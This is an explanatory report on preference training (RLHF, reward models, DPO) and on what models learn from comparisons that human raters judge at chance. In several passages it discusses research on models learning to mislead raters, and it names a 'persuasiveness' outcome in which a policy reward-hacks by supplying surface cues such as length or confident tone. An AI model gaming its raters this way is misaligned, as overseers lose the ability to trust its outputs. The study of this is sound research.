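# What preference training learns from comparisons where human raters perform at chance

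## How comparisons train a model, and three reasons raters split evenly

Preference training is a stage in building a language model. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they judge better, and train the model to produce responses more like the chosen ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, but most people can look at two and pick the better one.

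Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used preference training on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Preference training is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers often train on the result of that check instead. But leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive asset, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

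Preference training relies on people being able to tell the better response from the worse one. On the hardest material, they pick the better response about half the time, which is no better than chance. What a model learns from those comparisons depends on how training uses each choice to change the model, so this section explains that first.

### From a choice to a trained model

A rater is a person who reads two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and picks the better one. Some interfaces also let the rater record how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, though Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced these ratings to "A" or "B" before training. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per sitting by having raters rank between four and nine responses at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

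The developers then fit a reward model to these choices. This is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number, a score, where the original would predict the next word. Fitting it takes some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers A depend only on the margin, the difference between the two scores:

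$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how often one beats the other. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both doesn't change the prediction.

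Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose A currently scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The margin is 1, so the reward model predicts that 73 percent of raters will choose A. If a rater chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the margin with a push of 0.27. If a rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the margin with a push of 0.73. The pushes cancel when 73 raters in 100 choose A, so with enough raters on this one pair, the margin settles at the log odds of their choices. The loss doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if 73 raters in 100 choose a wrong answer, that answer gets the higher score.

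In practice, only a few raters, and often just one, compare each pair of responses, so the reward model's scores for that pair also depend on comparisons of other responses that share features with them. This is why the model can score responses to new prompts, but it also means that raters' habits on one set of prompts can affect its scores on another.

The last step trains the policy, the language model that people will actually use. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes highly scored responses more likely. Left alone, this process would drift toward odd text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

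$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The prompt is $x$, the response $y$, the policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the margin of 1 from before, the probability of A relative to B grows by a factor of $e^{2}$, about 7.4. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the trained policy writes A about seven times as often as B.

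Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the exact solution also runs backwards. If every reward function has one best policy, then a policy already implies a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, the rescaling constant, is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and drops out of the margin. Substituting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

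$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The developer trains the policy to raise the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, most strongly where the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. In the example, a policy that has raised the odds of A over B by a factor of 7.4 has an implied margin of $0.5 \times \ln 7.4$, or about 1, which corresponds to a 73 percent chance that A is preferred. DPO saves a good deal of engineering, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and uses the same labels.

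### Accuracy and agreement

Checking whether a rater chose wrongly requires a gold label, the best available judgement of which response is better. It can come from experts without time limits, from tests or from a proof. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had both rater choices and gold labels for the same material. Given a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word-pieces) and a question about it, their raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The gold label came from three to five people who had read the passage with no time limit.

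Accuracy is how often a rater's choice matches the gold label. Agreement is how often two raters make the same choice, right or wrong. Developers usually report agreement, since it needs no gold labels. For instance, Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6 percent agreement among the raters who produced their training data.

High agreement among raters does not guarantee accuracy. If every rater picks the longer response, and the longer response is better in half of the comparisons, agreement is 100 percent but accuracy is only 50 percent. If every rater flips a coin instead, accuracy is still 50 percent, and agreement falls to 50 percent as well. On questions with a right answer, low agreement is a reliable sign that raters are often wrong, because raters who are mostly right must mostly agree.

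*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes something close to the first case in real data. It re-examines 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each scored from 1 to 5. One crowdworker's scores correlate at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were clearly responding to something they shared. But their average correlates with the experts' average at 0.07 or less. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article being summarized, and hardly at all with which system wrote the summary. These are scores of single summaries, not comparisons, the experts worked under a different procedure, and Narayanan notes that the data do not prove either panel right. Still, anyone who checked only whether the crowdworkers agreed with each other would have judged their ratings sound.

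Accuracy also depends on the question having a correct answer. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes raters who supply evidence about a fact from raters who exercise authority, as a representative sample of the public might when it decides what a system should be allowed to say. Disagreement among raters who exercise authority is not a sign of failure, because there is no outside standard for them to meet. Coyne holds that agreement among raters who supply evidence suggests they are converging on a real standard, but Narayanan's crowdworkers are a reason to be cautious about that inference.

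### Why raters split down the middle

Suppose a hundred raters compare A and B, and fifty choose each. There are at least three possible reasons for an even split, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives a margin of zero for all of them.

**The responses are equally good.** Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT asked the user to choose between two answers with nearly the same content. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replies to a routine greeting, where a rater has nothing to prefer but must still produce a rating. The model should learn a margin of zero from such comparisons. The 2017 interface had one button for marking two clips as equally good and another for saying that the rater could not compare them. The researchers gave each clip half the label in the first case and discarded the comparison in the second. An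 interface that forces a choice records neither judgment.

**Raters want different things.** In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements in two preference datasets by cause. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response spends 356 words on factors to consider, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. A rater who likes thoroughness and a rater who likes brevity will differ, and neither has made a mistake. Length figured in 38 percent of the disagreements in one dataset and 44 percent in the other. Raters sometimes also interpret the question itself differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A margin of zero is a poor summary of such a split because it doesn't distinguish raters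 with firm, opposing preferences from raters with no preference.

**One response is better, but raters cannot tell.** Suppose two programs solve the same problem, except that one fails when the input contains very large numbers. The raters Wen and colleagues studied had ten minutes per program and typically wrote two or three simple tests, without large or complicated inputs. Both programs would pass tests like those. The benchmark's own suite, with about 34 tests per problem, exposes the failure, so the gold label records which program is better, but a rater with ten minutes cannot detect the difference.

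A comparison is a chance-level item if one response is truly better but raters choose it only about 50 percent of the time. Few comparisons get enough labels to measure rater accuracy on each one, so in practice researchers identify a class of comparisons on which raters score about 50 percent overall. That average could mean that raters split evenly on each item, or that most raters favor the same response on each item and are right on half of the items.

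The usual statistical assumptions do not cover these items, where the responses differ greatly in quality but raters cannot see the difference. Under Bradley–Terry, raters become unreliable as the gap between two responses shrinks. To allow for careless mistakes, Christiano and colleagues added a flat 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, however obvious the choice. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) state the underlying assumption of their own model, that people recognize the better behaviour when they see it, and add that this will be less true where people have less expertise.

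Telling the three causes apart without gold labels is hard. Asking the same rater again a week later helps a little, since someone with a firm taste will repeat the choice and someone who guessed may not. But a rater who always falls for a confident tone will repeat the choice too. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset of judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, four raters explained their labels, then judged everyone's explanations, including their own. A label that its own rater no longer accepted counted as an error, and one that its rater still stood by could count as a legitimate difference. This method catches slips, but it catches a hidden flaw only if one of the raters saw the flaw and wrote it down. Likewise, Zhang and colleagues attributed 14 percent of disagreements in one dataset and 24 percent in the other to errors, but any error that the analysts also missed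 would have been counted under another cause.

### Noise, persuasiveness or nothing

There are three candidate answers to what a model learns from chance-level items, and they predict different things.

If raters split evenly because of noise, their mistakes are random, meaning that no feature of the responses predicts them. Training still fits the reward model to the labels, so the model picks up accidental patterns that make it worse at ranking other pairs.

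Preference training may teach a model to be persuasive. In that case, raters who cannot tell which response is right rely on a surface cue, such as length or confident tone, that pushes many of them the same way regardless of correctness. The reward model learns the cue, and the policy learns to supply it. Wen and colleagues reason that the reward model imitates the raters, including their weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the reward model may also end up exploiting the raters. This would be reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward without doing the intended task better.

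If the answer is nothing, the labels cancel out, and the model ends up about where it would have been without them.

| Candidate answer | Can surface features predict raters' choices on these items? | What changes when developers add these items to the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | No | The reward model ranks other pairs less accurately, with no consistent direction to its errors |
| Persuasiveness | Yes | Raters approve more responses, including more wrong ones, while correctness stays flat |
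| Nothing | No | No measurable change |

The clean experiment trains two policies, one with the chance-level items and one without. It compares their correctness against gold labels, how often raters approve of their responses, and their false positive rates, meaning the share of wrong responses that raters accept as correct. Correctness alone is not enough, because a policy that has become more persuasive can get as many answers right as one that has learned nothing. Raters can also guess on one kind of problem and follow a cue on another. Checking whether they guess or follow a cue is the easiest part, because it doesn't require training a model, only having several raters judge the same items and comparing their judgments with gold labels.

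## What studies of rater agreement show about the hardest items

Few preference datasets allow that check, because developers usually have a second person judge only a sample of the comparisons and then publish one agreement figure for the whole dataset. Two raters choosing at random would agree 50 percent of the time.

### Agreement figures since 2020

The early figures come from fairly simple material. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had OpenAI contractors compare short summaries of Reddit posts. The contractors agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73 percent. For InstructGPT, two years later, contractors who produced none of the training data agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, compared with the 72.6 percent already given for those who did. In *Training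 a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a model and pick the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time.

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals judging work from their own field agreed only 71 percent of the time, even though they spent over an hour on average on each comparison. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, where the finished work might be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. Graders saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work.

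Some of that disagreement is probably legitimate, since the graders also weighed style, format and relevance. The figure also isn't quite comparable with the older ones, because GDPval's graders could call a tie, and a tie from one grader against a win from another counts as half an agreement. Graders who picked at random among win, loss and tie would score 56 percent on this measure, not 50.

Agreement falls further when nobody can check the work. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and a higher score counted as a preference. Before discussing the proposals, researchers preferred the same one 53 percent of the time.

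The researchers then met in pairs to discuss their disagreements, and Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 of these by cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 9 percent, one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6 percent both found the text confusing. All of these look like errors. Another 21 percent came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is closer to a difference in preferences. The largest group, 23 percent, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In those cases one researcher was presumably closer to the truth, but nobody could tell which without running the experiment.

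Agreement this low makes other results hard to interpret. In a side study, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare the model's proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each kind won about half the time. The researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so Baig and colleagues attributed the even split mostly to noise rather than to equal quality.

### From agreement to accuracy

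Turning an agreement figure into an accuracy takes some assumptions. The simplest are that each rater picks the better response with the same probability $p$ on every item, and that one rater's mistakes are independent of another's. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement $A$ is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}\right)$$

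Under these assumptions, 63 percent agreement implies an accuracy of about 75.5 percent. InstructGPT's 72.6 percent implies 84 percent, and the 53 percent from TASTE implies 62 percent. (The equation has a second solution, in which raters are wrong 75.5 percent of the time. Anyone using the formula has to assume that raters do better than chance.)

Anthropic's 63 percent is the agreement rate between researchers and crowdworkers, who are unlikely to be equally accurate. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their agreement rate is $A$, then $(2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1) = 2A - 1$. If the researchers were right 90 percent of the time, the crowdworkers would be right only 66 percent of the time.

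The assumption that every item is equally hard matters more. If 74 percent of the items are coin flips and raters are unanimous on the other 26 percent, they agree on half of the coin flips (37 percent of all items) and on all of the rest, so agreement is again 63 percent. But even if the unanimous raters are always right, average accuracy is 63 percent rather than 75.5. About three quarters of the labels in this dataset carry no information about which response is better, whereas every label carries some when all items are equally hard.

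These are two cases of a general formula. If $p$ varies from item to item, with average $\bar{p}$, then

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(\bar{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The last term is the spread in difficulty, which raises agreement without raising average accuracy. So if two raters drawn at random from the same large pool agree 63 percent of the time, average accuracy is at most 75.5 percent, the figure the simple formula gives.

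Adding a third rater does not help to tell the two datasets apart. With two options, three raters are either unanimous or split two to one, and a two-to-one split always contains one agreeing pair out of three. The pairwise agreement rate therefore determines the share of unanimous items, which is 44.5 percent in both datasets. Four raters are unanimous on 33 percent of items if every item is equally hard, and on 35 percent if raters choose at random on most items. With ten raters, those shares are about 6 percent and 26 percent.

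A high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement on the doubtful cases, and *DelegationBench* (2026) contains an extreme example. Two reviewers checked 200 actions by AI agents and agreed on whether the action was correct in 95.5 percent of cases. One reviewer marked 197 actions correct and 3 uncertain, while the other marked 192 correct and 8 incorrect. Since the first never used "incorrect" and the second never used "uncertain", they could agree only on actions that both marked correct. They disagreed on all nine actions that at least one of them marked uncertain or incorrect.

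A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each person uses each label, and divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. Because these reviewers called nearly everything correct, they would agree on 94.6 percent of actions by chance, and kappa is only 0.17. They mostly differed over whether "correct" covers a safer substitute for the requested action, so neither had necessarily made a mistake.

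Difficulty also depends on which models produce the responses. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the least capable models, whose work graders could most easily distinguish from a professional's. Agreement measured on last year's model may therefore overstate agreement on this year's, even with the same raters and tasks.

### Why shared errors break the calculation

The simple formula also fails if raters make the same mistakes. If each rater is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of items, and both are wrong on a share $c$, then

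$$A = 1 - 2\varepsilon + 2c$$

If two raters are each right only 60 percent of the time, so that $\varepsilon = 0.4$, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 16 percent of items and they agree on 52 percent. If both are wrong on 21.5 percent instead, agreement rises to 63 percent. The simple formula would then put their accuracy at 75.5 percent, because the extra 5.5 percentage points of shared error cannot be detected from the agreement rate. In the limiting case from the previous section, where every rater picks the longer response, agreement is perfect but accuracy is still at chance.

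Statistical methods for noisy raters often assume that raters make errors independently. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each rater $r$ a quality $q_r$ between 0 and 1. With probability $q_r$ the rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, and otherwise flips a fair coin. The method estimates the qualities and scores together, giving raters a higher quality when their choices match the scores. This suits inattentive raters, the case Aczel and colleagues had in mind (two of the three worked for a company that sells such ratings).

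Careful raters guess on the same chance-level items and are reliable on the rest, and a single quality score per rater cannot represent that pattern. If most raters follow a shared cue, the scores will come to reflect the cue, and the procedure will give less weight to the few raters who did not follow it.

### Repeat ratings

Researchers can learn more about an even split by asking raters for more than one choice. The table shows what to expect from three such checks.

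| Situation | The same rater judges the pair again | The rater has "tie" and "cannot tell" buttons | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | Repeats the choice about half the time | Presses "tie" | Neither response is better |
| Raters want different things | Usually repeats the choice | Presses neither | No single response is better for everyone |
| One is better and raters guess | Repeats the choice about half the time | Presses "cannot tell" | Raters are right about half the time |
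| One is better and raters follow cues | Usually repeats the choice | Presses neither | Errors line up with the cues |

Only the gold labels separate a firm taste from a consistent mistake.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked two existing datasets for cases where the same person had rated closely similar items. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Both datasets contain scores of single items, on scales that run up to 100, rather than choices between two items. The researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PluriHarms, 36 percent of pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper reports 20 percent in its main analysis of 683 pairs and 55 percent in an appendix that covers about 44,000.

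The most direct evidence is a set of 44 cases from PRISM in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model twice, at least 15 points apart. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference in 25 of the 44 cases, including this one. They attributed another 14 to raters who could reasonably have judged by different standards on different days. The case closest to a chance-level item is an accurate answer about whether one may bury a geocache, which scored 89 once and 15 another time. These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being reversals. The raters also scored replies within conversations, and the earlier turns may have differed.

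Wording also affected ratings. One PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls, and a score of 0 to essentially the same request, worded differently. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 17 percent of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Their best-known result is that leaving out the more inconsistent PluriHarms raters flipped the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts. They gave each rater an inconsistency score, then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking the majority view on whether the prompt was harmful. In an appendix, they report 17 flipped prompts with only the more consistent half of the raters and 11 with only the less consistent half, but they don't explain how these counts produce the 18.6 percent. The more consistent half also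 rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so dropping inconsistent raters makes the labels stricter as well as less noisy.

The study doesn't show that the more consistent raters were right, because PluriHarms has no gold labels for harm. The inconsistency score measures how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, relative to how much that person's scores vary in general. It doesn't use repeat ratings of the same prompt. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 100 therefore counts as perfectly consistent, while one who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones looks less consistent. Some labels would also flip with any change of panel, because a prompt near the midpoint can get either label depending on who rates it. The natural baseline is the number of labels that flip when a random half of the raters drops out.

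Ghafouri and colleagues show that some ratings in widely used datasets do not reflect a stable opinion. Inconsistency varied gradually from rater to rater, so a developer could not remove the problem by screening out a few careless people. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the variation. The researchers point out that consistency checks cannot catch a rater who misunderstands the criterion in the same way every time. They also leave open whether dropping or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

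A cheaper form of repetition is to show the same pair in the opposite order. A rater who always picks the first response will be right half the time if the order is random, and two such raters will agree completely if they see the same order. Swapping the order reveals the bias because these raters then pick the other response. AI judges also have this weakness. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, some models' stated probability of preferring a given proposal moved by up to 25 percentage points, though part of that was ordinary variation between runs.

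### What a forced choice erases

A forced choice records which response the rater chose but not how they decided. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two states in which a person may choose arbitrarily. In conflict, the person has strong reasons on both sides, as when a runaway trolley will hit either their mother or a thousand strangers. In indifference, the person has no reason on either side, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A dataset would record both choices in the same way.

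Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are a special case of their own model, one that reduces all of a person's reasons to a single difference between scores and treats indecision as only noise. They also simulated people who settled their indecision in other ways, such as always deferring to one priority or answering at random. A learner designed for ordinary noise was much less accurate on some measures and slightly less accurate on others. Letting the simulated people report that they were undecided reduced the number of questions the learner needed. The simulations assume that people can recognize and report their own indecision.

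Chance-level items involve a third state, not knowing, which differs from being torn or indifferent. Someone comparing two long proofs they cannot follow may be sure that one is right and care a great deal which, but be unable to find out. A "tie" button does not record this. Statisticians extended Bradley–Terry to allow ties in the 1960s and 1970s, but those models treat a tie as evidence that the two scores are close, whereas a valid proof and an invalid one should have scores that are far apart. Raters therefore need separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot tell", as in the 2017 robotics experiments, so that training can use the first answer and discard the second.

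A forced choice also hides whether the losing response was any good. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three replies separately, with three people judging each prompt. The prompts were about locally contested matters. Even the year of the country's independence can have two answers, 1957 for Malaya and 1963 for the federation that became Malaysia. On 85 of 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the three replies. If only the most accepted reply counts, the reply in the first position won on 57 prompts and the one in the third position on 14. But majorities accepted the first reply on 79 prompts and the third on 73, so the apparent gap comes almost entirely from picking a single winner.

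Chua and colleagues take this as evidence that several replies are valid at once, and the participants' written reasons give some support for that view. The count of 85 adds little support, because participants accepted 65 percent of all replies, and random acceptance at that rate would also have given two or more replies a majority on about 80 percent of prompts. Accept-or-reject ratings can reveal more than forced choices, but they need the same checks for guessing.

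### Confidence and response time

Asking raters how sure they are takes almost no effort, but in TASTE their answers were of little use in predicting agreement until the researchers had talked to each other. Before discussion, agreement with other researchers was 59 percent for preferences held with strong confidence, 49 percent for medium and 56 percent for weak. After discussion, it rose to 68 percent for strong confidence and fell to 42 percent for medium and 46 percent for weak. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, which was 49 percent afterwards. One reading is that talking to a colleague taught the researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence.

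The 68 percent figure is based on only 58 comparisons, 30 of them from a single researcher. That researcher's agreement with others rose only from 59 to 62 percent, so most of the gain comes from the remaining 28 comparisons, spread over six people.

The size of the preference was at least as informative. When the two scores differed by at least two points, agreement among the confident, post-discussion preferences rose to 83 percent within a prompt, and from 64 to 79 percent across prompts. Requiring a gap that large also removed most of the data, leaving 147 of 914 comparisons.

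Baig and colleagues used both filters to build the final benchmark of 92 pairs that looked clear-cut. The labels are one researcher's preferences. Baig and colleagues estimate expert accuracy at 77 percent, which this report calls agreement because it measures how often other researchers' scores favored the same option as the label. Even on these pairs, the best AI judge matched the label 60 percent of the time, and every other model they tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

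Limited time is another possible reason for the low agreement. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that reading and discussing each proposal took about ten minutes in total, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. GDPval's graders spent more than an hour on each comparison and agreed much more often, though they judged finished work rather than plans.

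Response times are easy to record but hard to interpret. A rater may take a long time because they are checking carefully or because the two responses are nearly equal in quality. A quick answer can come from a rater who sees an obvious flaw, judges by length, or has given up. Response times become useful once gold labels show whether slow or quick answers tend to be wrong.

### Gold labels on a sample

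Developers can estimate rater accuracy with gold labels for only part of a dataset. Checking 100 comparisons on which raters are near chance gives their accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, and checking 400 gives it to within 5. The choice of comparisons matters more than the number. A random sample may contain few hard items, and a sample of only the items raters disagree on will miss those where a shared cue led everyone to choose the same wrong response. The sample should therefore include both disagreements and agreements, particularly on kinds of problems that raters have too little time or knowledge to check.

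*The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of judgment in long tasks, labels decisions by how the work turned out. On one group of its engineering questions, pairs of judges that saw only the two candidate options agreed 51.7 percent of the time, largely because the benchmark was filtered for questions that the options alone do not settle. When human reviewers learned the outcome, 170 of their 172 clear choices matched the label. The two figures may cover different questions, and knowing an outcome tends to make it seem obvious. Still, the reviewers would probably not have matched the label so consistently if the judges' near-chance agreement had come from equally good options or merely from differences in what the judges wanted.

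## What random labels teach

If gold labels and repeat ratings show that raters are guessing on a set of hard comparisons, each label is a coin flip that no feature of the two responses predicts. Mistakes that lean toward a shared cue have a different effect. If many raters judge each pair, a reward model trained on these random labels learns to score the two responses about equally. If only one rater judges each pair, as is usual, the outcome depends on whether the model memorizes individual labels and on what it learns from the rest of the data.

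### With many labels, the best margin is zero

With enough labels on one pair, the margin settles at the log odds of the raters' choices, as in the earlier example. If a share $p$ of raters choose A over B, the slope of the average loss at a margin of $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest at

$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The best margin for A over B is 2.94 when 95 percent of raters choose A, but zero when only 50 percent do, even if A is a valid proof and B is worthless.

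In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect using a flip rate $e$, the chance that a label is wrong. They assume that one response in each pair is truly better, so raters choose it with probability $1-e$. The best margin then shrinks toward zero as $e$ rises toward 0.5.

When the margin is zero, training doesn't change the policy's preference between the two responses. If the starting model writes four flawed proofs for every valid one, the trained policy does too.

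Random labels can erase a correct judgment that the reward model learned from other items. Suppose the model already ranks a randomly labeled pair correctly, with a margin of 2. Half of the labels agree with that ranking and widen the margin with a push of 0.12, while the other half disagree and narrow it with a push of 0.88. On average, the labels pull the margin back toward zero.

### With one label, the model can memorize the flip

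When a pair has only one label, the observed share of raters choosing A is either 0 or 100 percent, and the log odds are infinite. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows in the direction of the label, even if the label is wrong. It is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give an example with three responses in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. The first has a true score of 1 and the other two have true scores of 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. The thousand labels put the estimated margin between the first two close to its true value. The single label sends the estimated margin between the first and third to plus infinity with probability 0.73 and to minus infinity with probability 0.27. If it goes to minus infinity, a policy trained hard enough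 on these scores settles on the third response, which is worse than the first. If raters were guessing on that comparison, the probability of this would be 0.5 instead of 0.27.

Wang and colleagues point out that flipped labels often contradict a confident ranking by the model, and that such pairs produce the largest gradients. A model with enough capacity can fit a flipped label by learning some peculiarity of the two texts. This lowers the training loss, but the peculiarity may then distort the scores of other responses.

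The usual precaution is to stop training early. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that a reward model's loss on unseen comparisons can rise after one pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest replacing each all-or-nothing label during training with a softer one based partly on the model's current prediction. Pairs compared many times still end up with about the right margin, and pairs compared very few times have little influence.

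However, reward models do not always memorize random labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced every label in the HelpSteer2 dataset with a random one, then trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on it for five passes. The labels had seven levels, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. The model's fit to its training labels barely improved, so it had not memorized them. A closely related model, trained by the same method on the original labels, predicted the exact level for 60 percent of training comparisons and 30 percent of unseen ones. That gap suggests some memorization, which seems to be easier when the labels also contain a real pattern.

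### Mixing coin flips with good labels

Real datasets also contain easy items. Suppose half the items are easy and raters are right on 95 percent of them, while they guess on the other half. Suppose also that each pair contains one correct and one incorrect response, and that the reward model has a single adjustable weight, which it adds to the score of any correct response.

Training on the easy items alone would give a weight of 2.94. On the mixture, raters choose the correct response 72.5 percent of the time, so the weight is $\log(0.725/0.275)$, or 0.97. The random labels reduce the weight by two thirds, but it still has the right sign. Chance is unlikely to reverse the sign in a dataset of 200 labels, since about 145 of them would favor the correct response.

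The smaller weight makes the policy favor correct responses less strongly. With $\beta = 0.5$, a weight of 2.94 multiplies the odds of a correct response by 361, and a weight of 0.97 multiplies them by about 7. If the reward model measured only correctness, the developer could fix this by dividing $\beta$ by three. But if raters also like a polite tone, and like it equally on hard and easy items, the random labels reduce only the weight on correctness. Lowering $\beta$ amplifies the effect of both weights, so politeness counts for more relative to correctness than it would have without the hard items.

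If a more flexible reward model can recognize hard items, it can learn a margin of 2.94 on the easy items and zero on the hard ones, which fits the labels better. It then ranks responses to the hard items less accurately than the simpler model, which has to use the same weight for every item and so gives correct responses a margin of 0.97 even on the hard ones. Removing the comparisons that raters labeled at chance would help both models, provided the developer could find them without also removing useful comparisons.

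### When an even split is informative

A standard result in statistics seems to contradict this. Fisher information measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. The higher it is, the fewer observations are needed for a given precision. One Bradley–Terry label carries $p(1-p)$ of information about the margin, where $p$ is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. This peaks at 0.25 when raters split evenly and falls to 0.0475 when 95 percent of them agree. So a label on an evenly split comparison should provide about as much information as five labels on an obvious one.

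*Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information to decide which pairs of responses to send to raters. It explains the idea with chess, where a match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about the strength of either.

An even split among raters is informative if it happens because the two responses are close in quality. Chess players of equal strength also split their games, and the games are still a good measure of strength. But raters who cannot follow a proof would choose the same way even if one proof were much better than the other, so their choices don't measure quality.

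Adding a sensitivity $b$ to the formula makes the difference visible. If $\Delta$ is the true difference in quality, the chance of choosing A becomes $\sigma(b\Delta)$. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the information about $\Delta$ in one label is then

$$I = b^2\,p(1-p)$$

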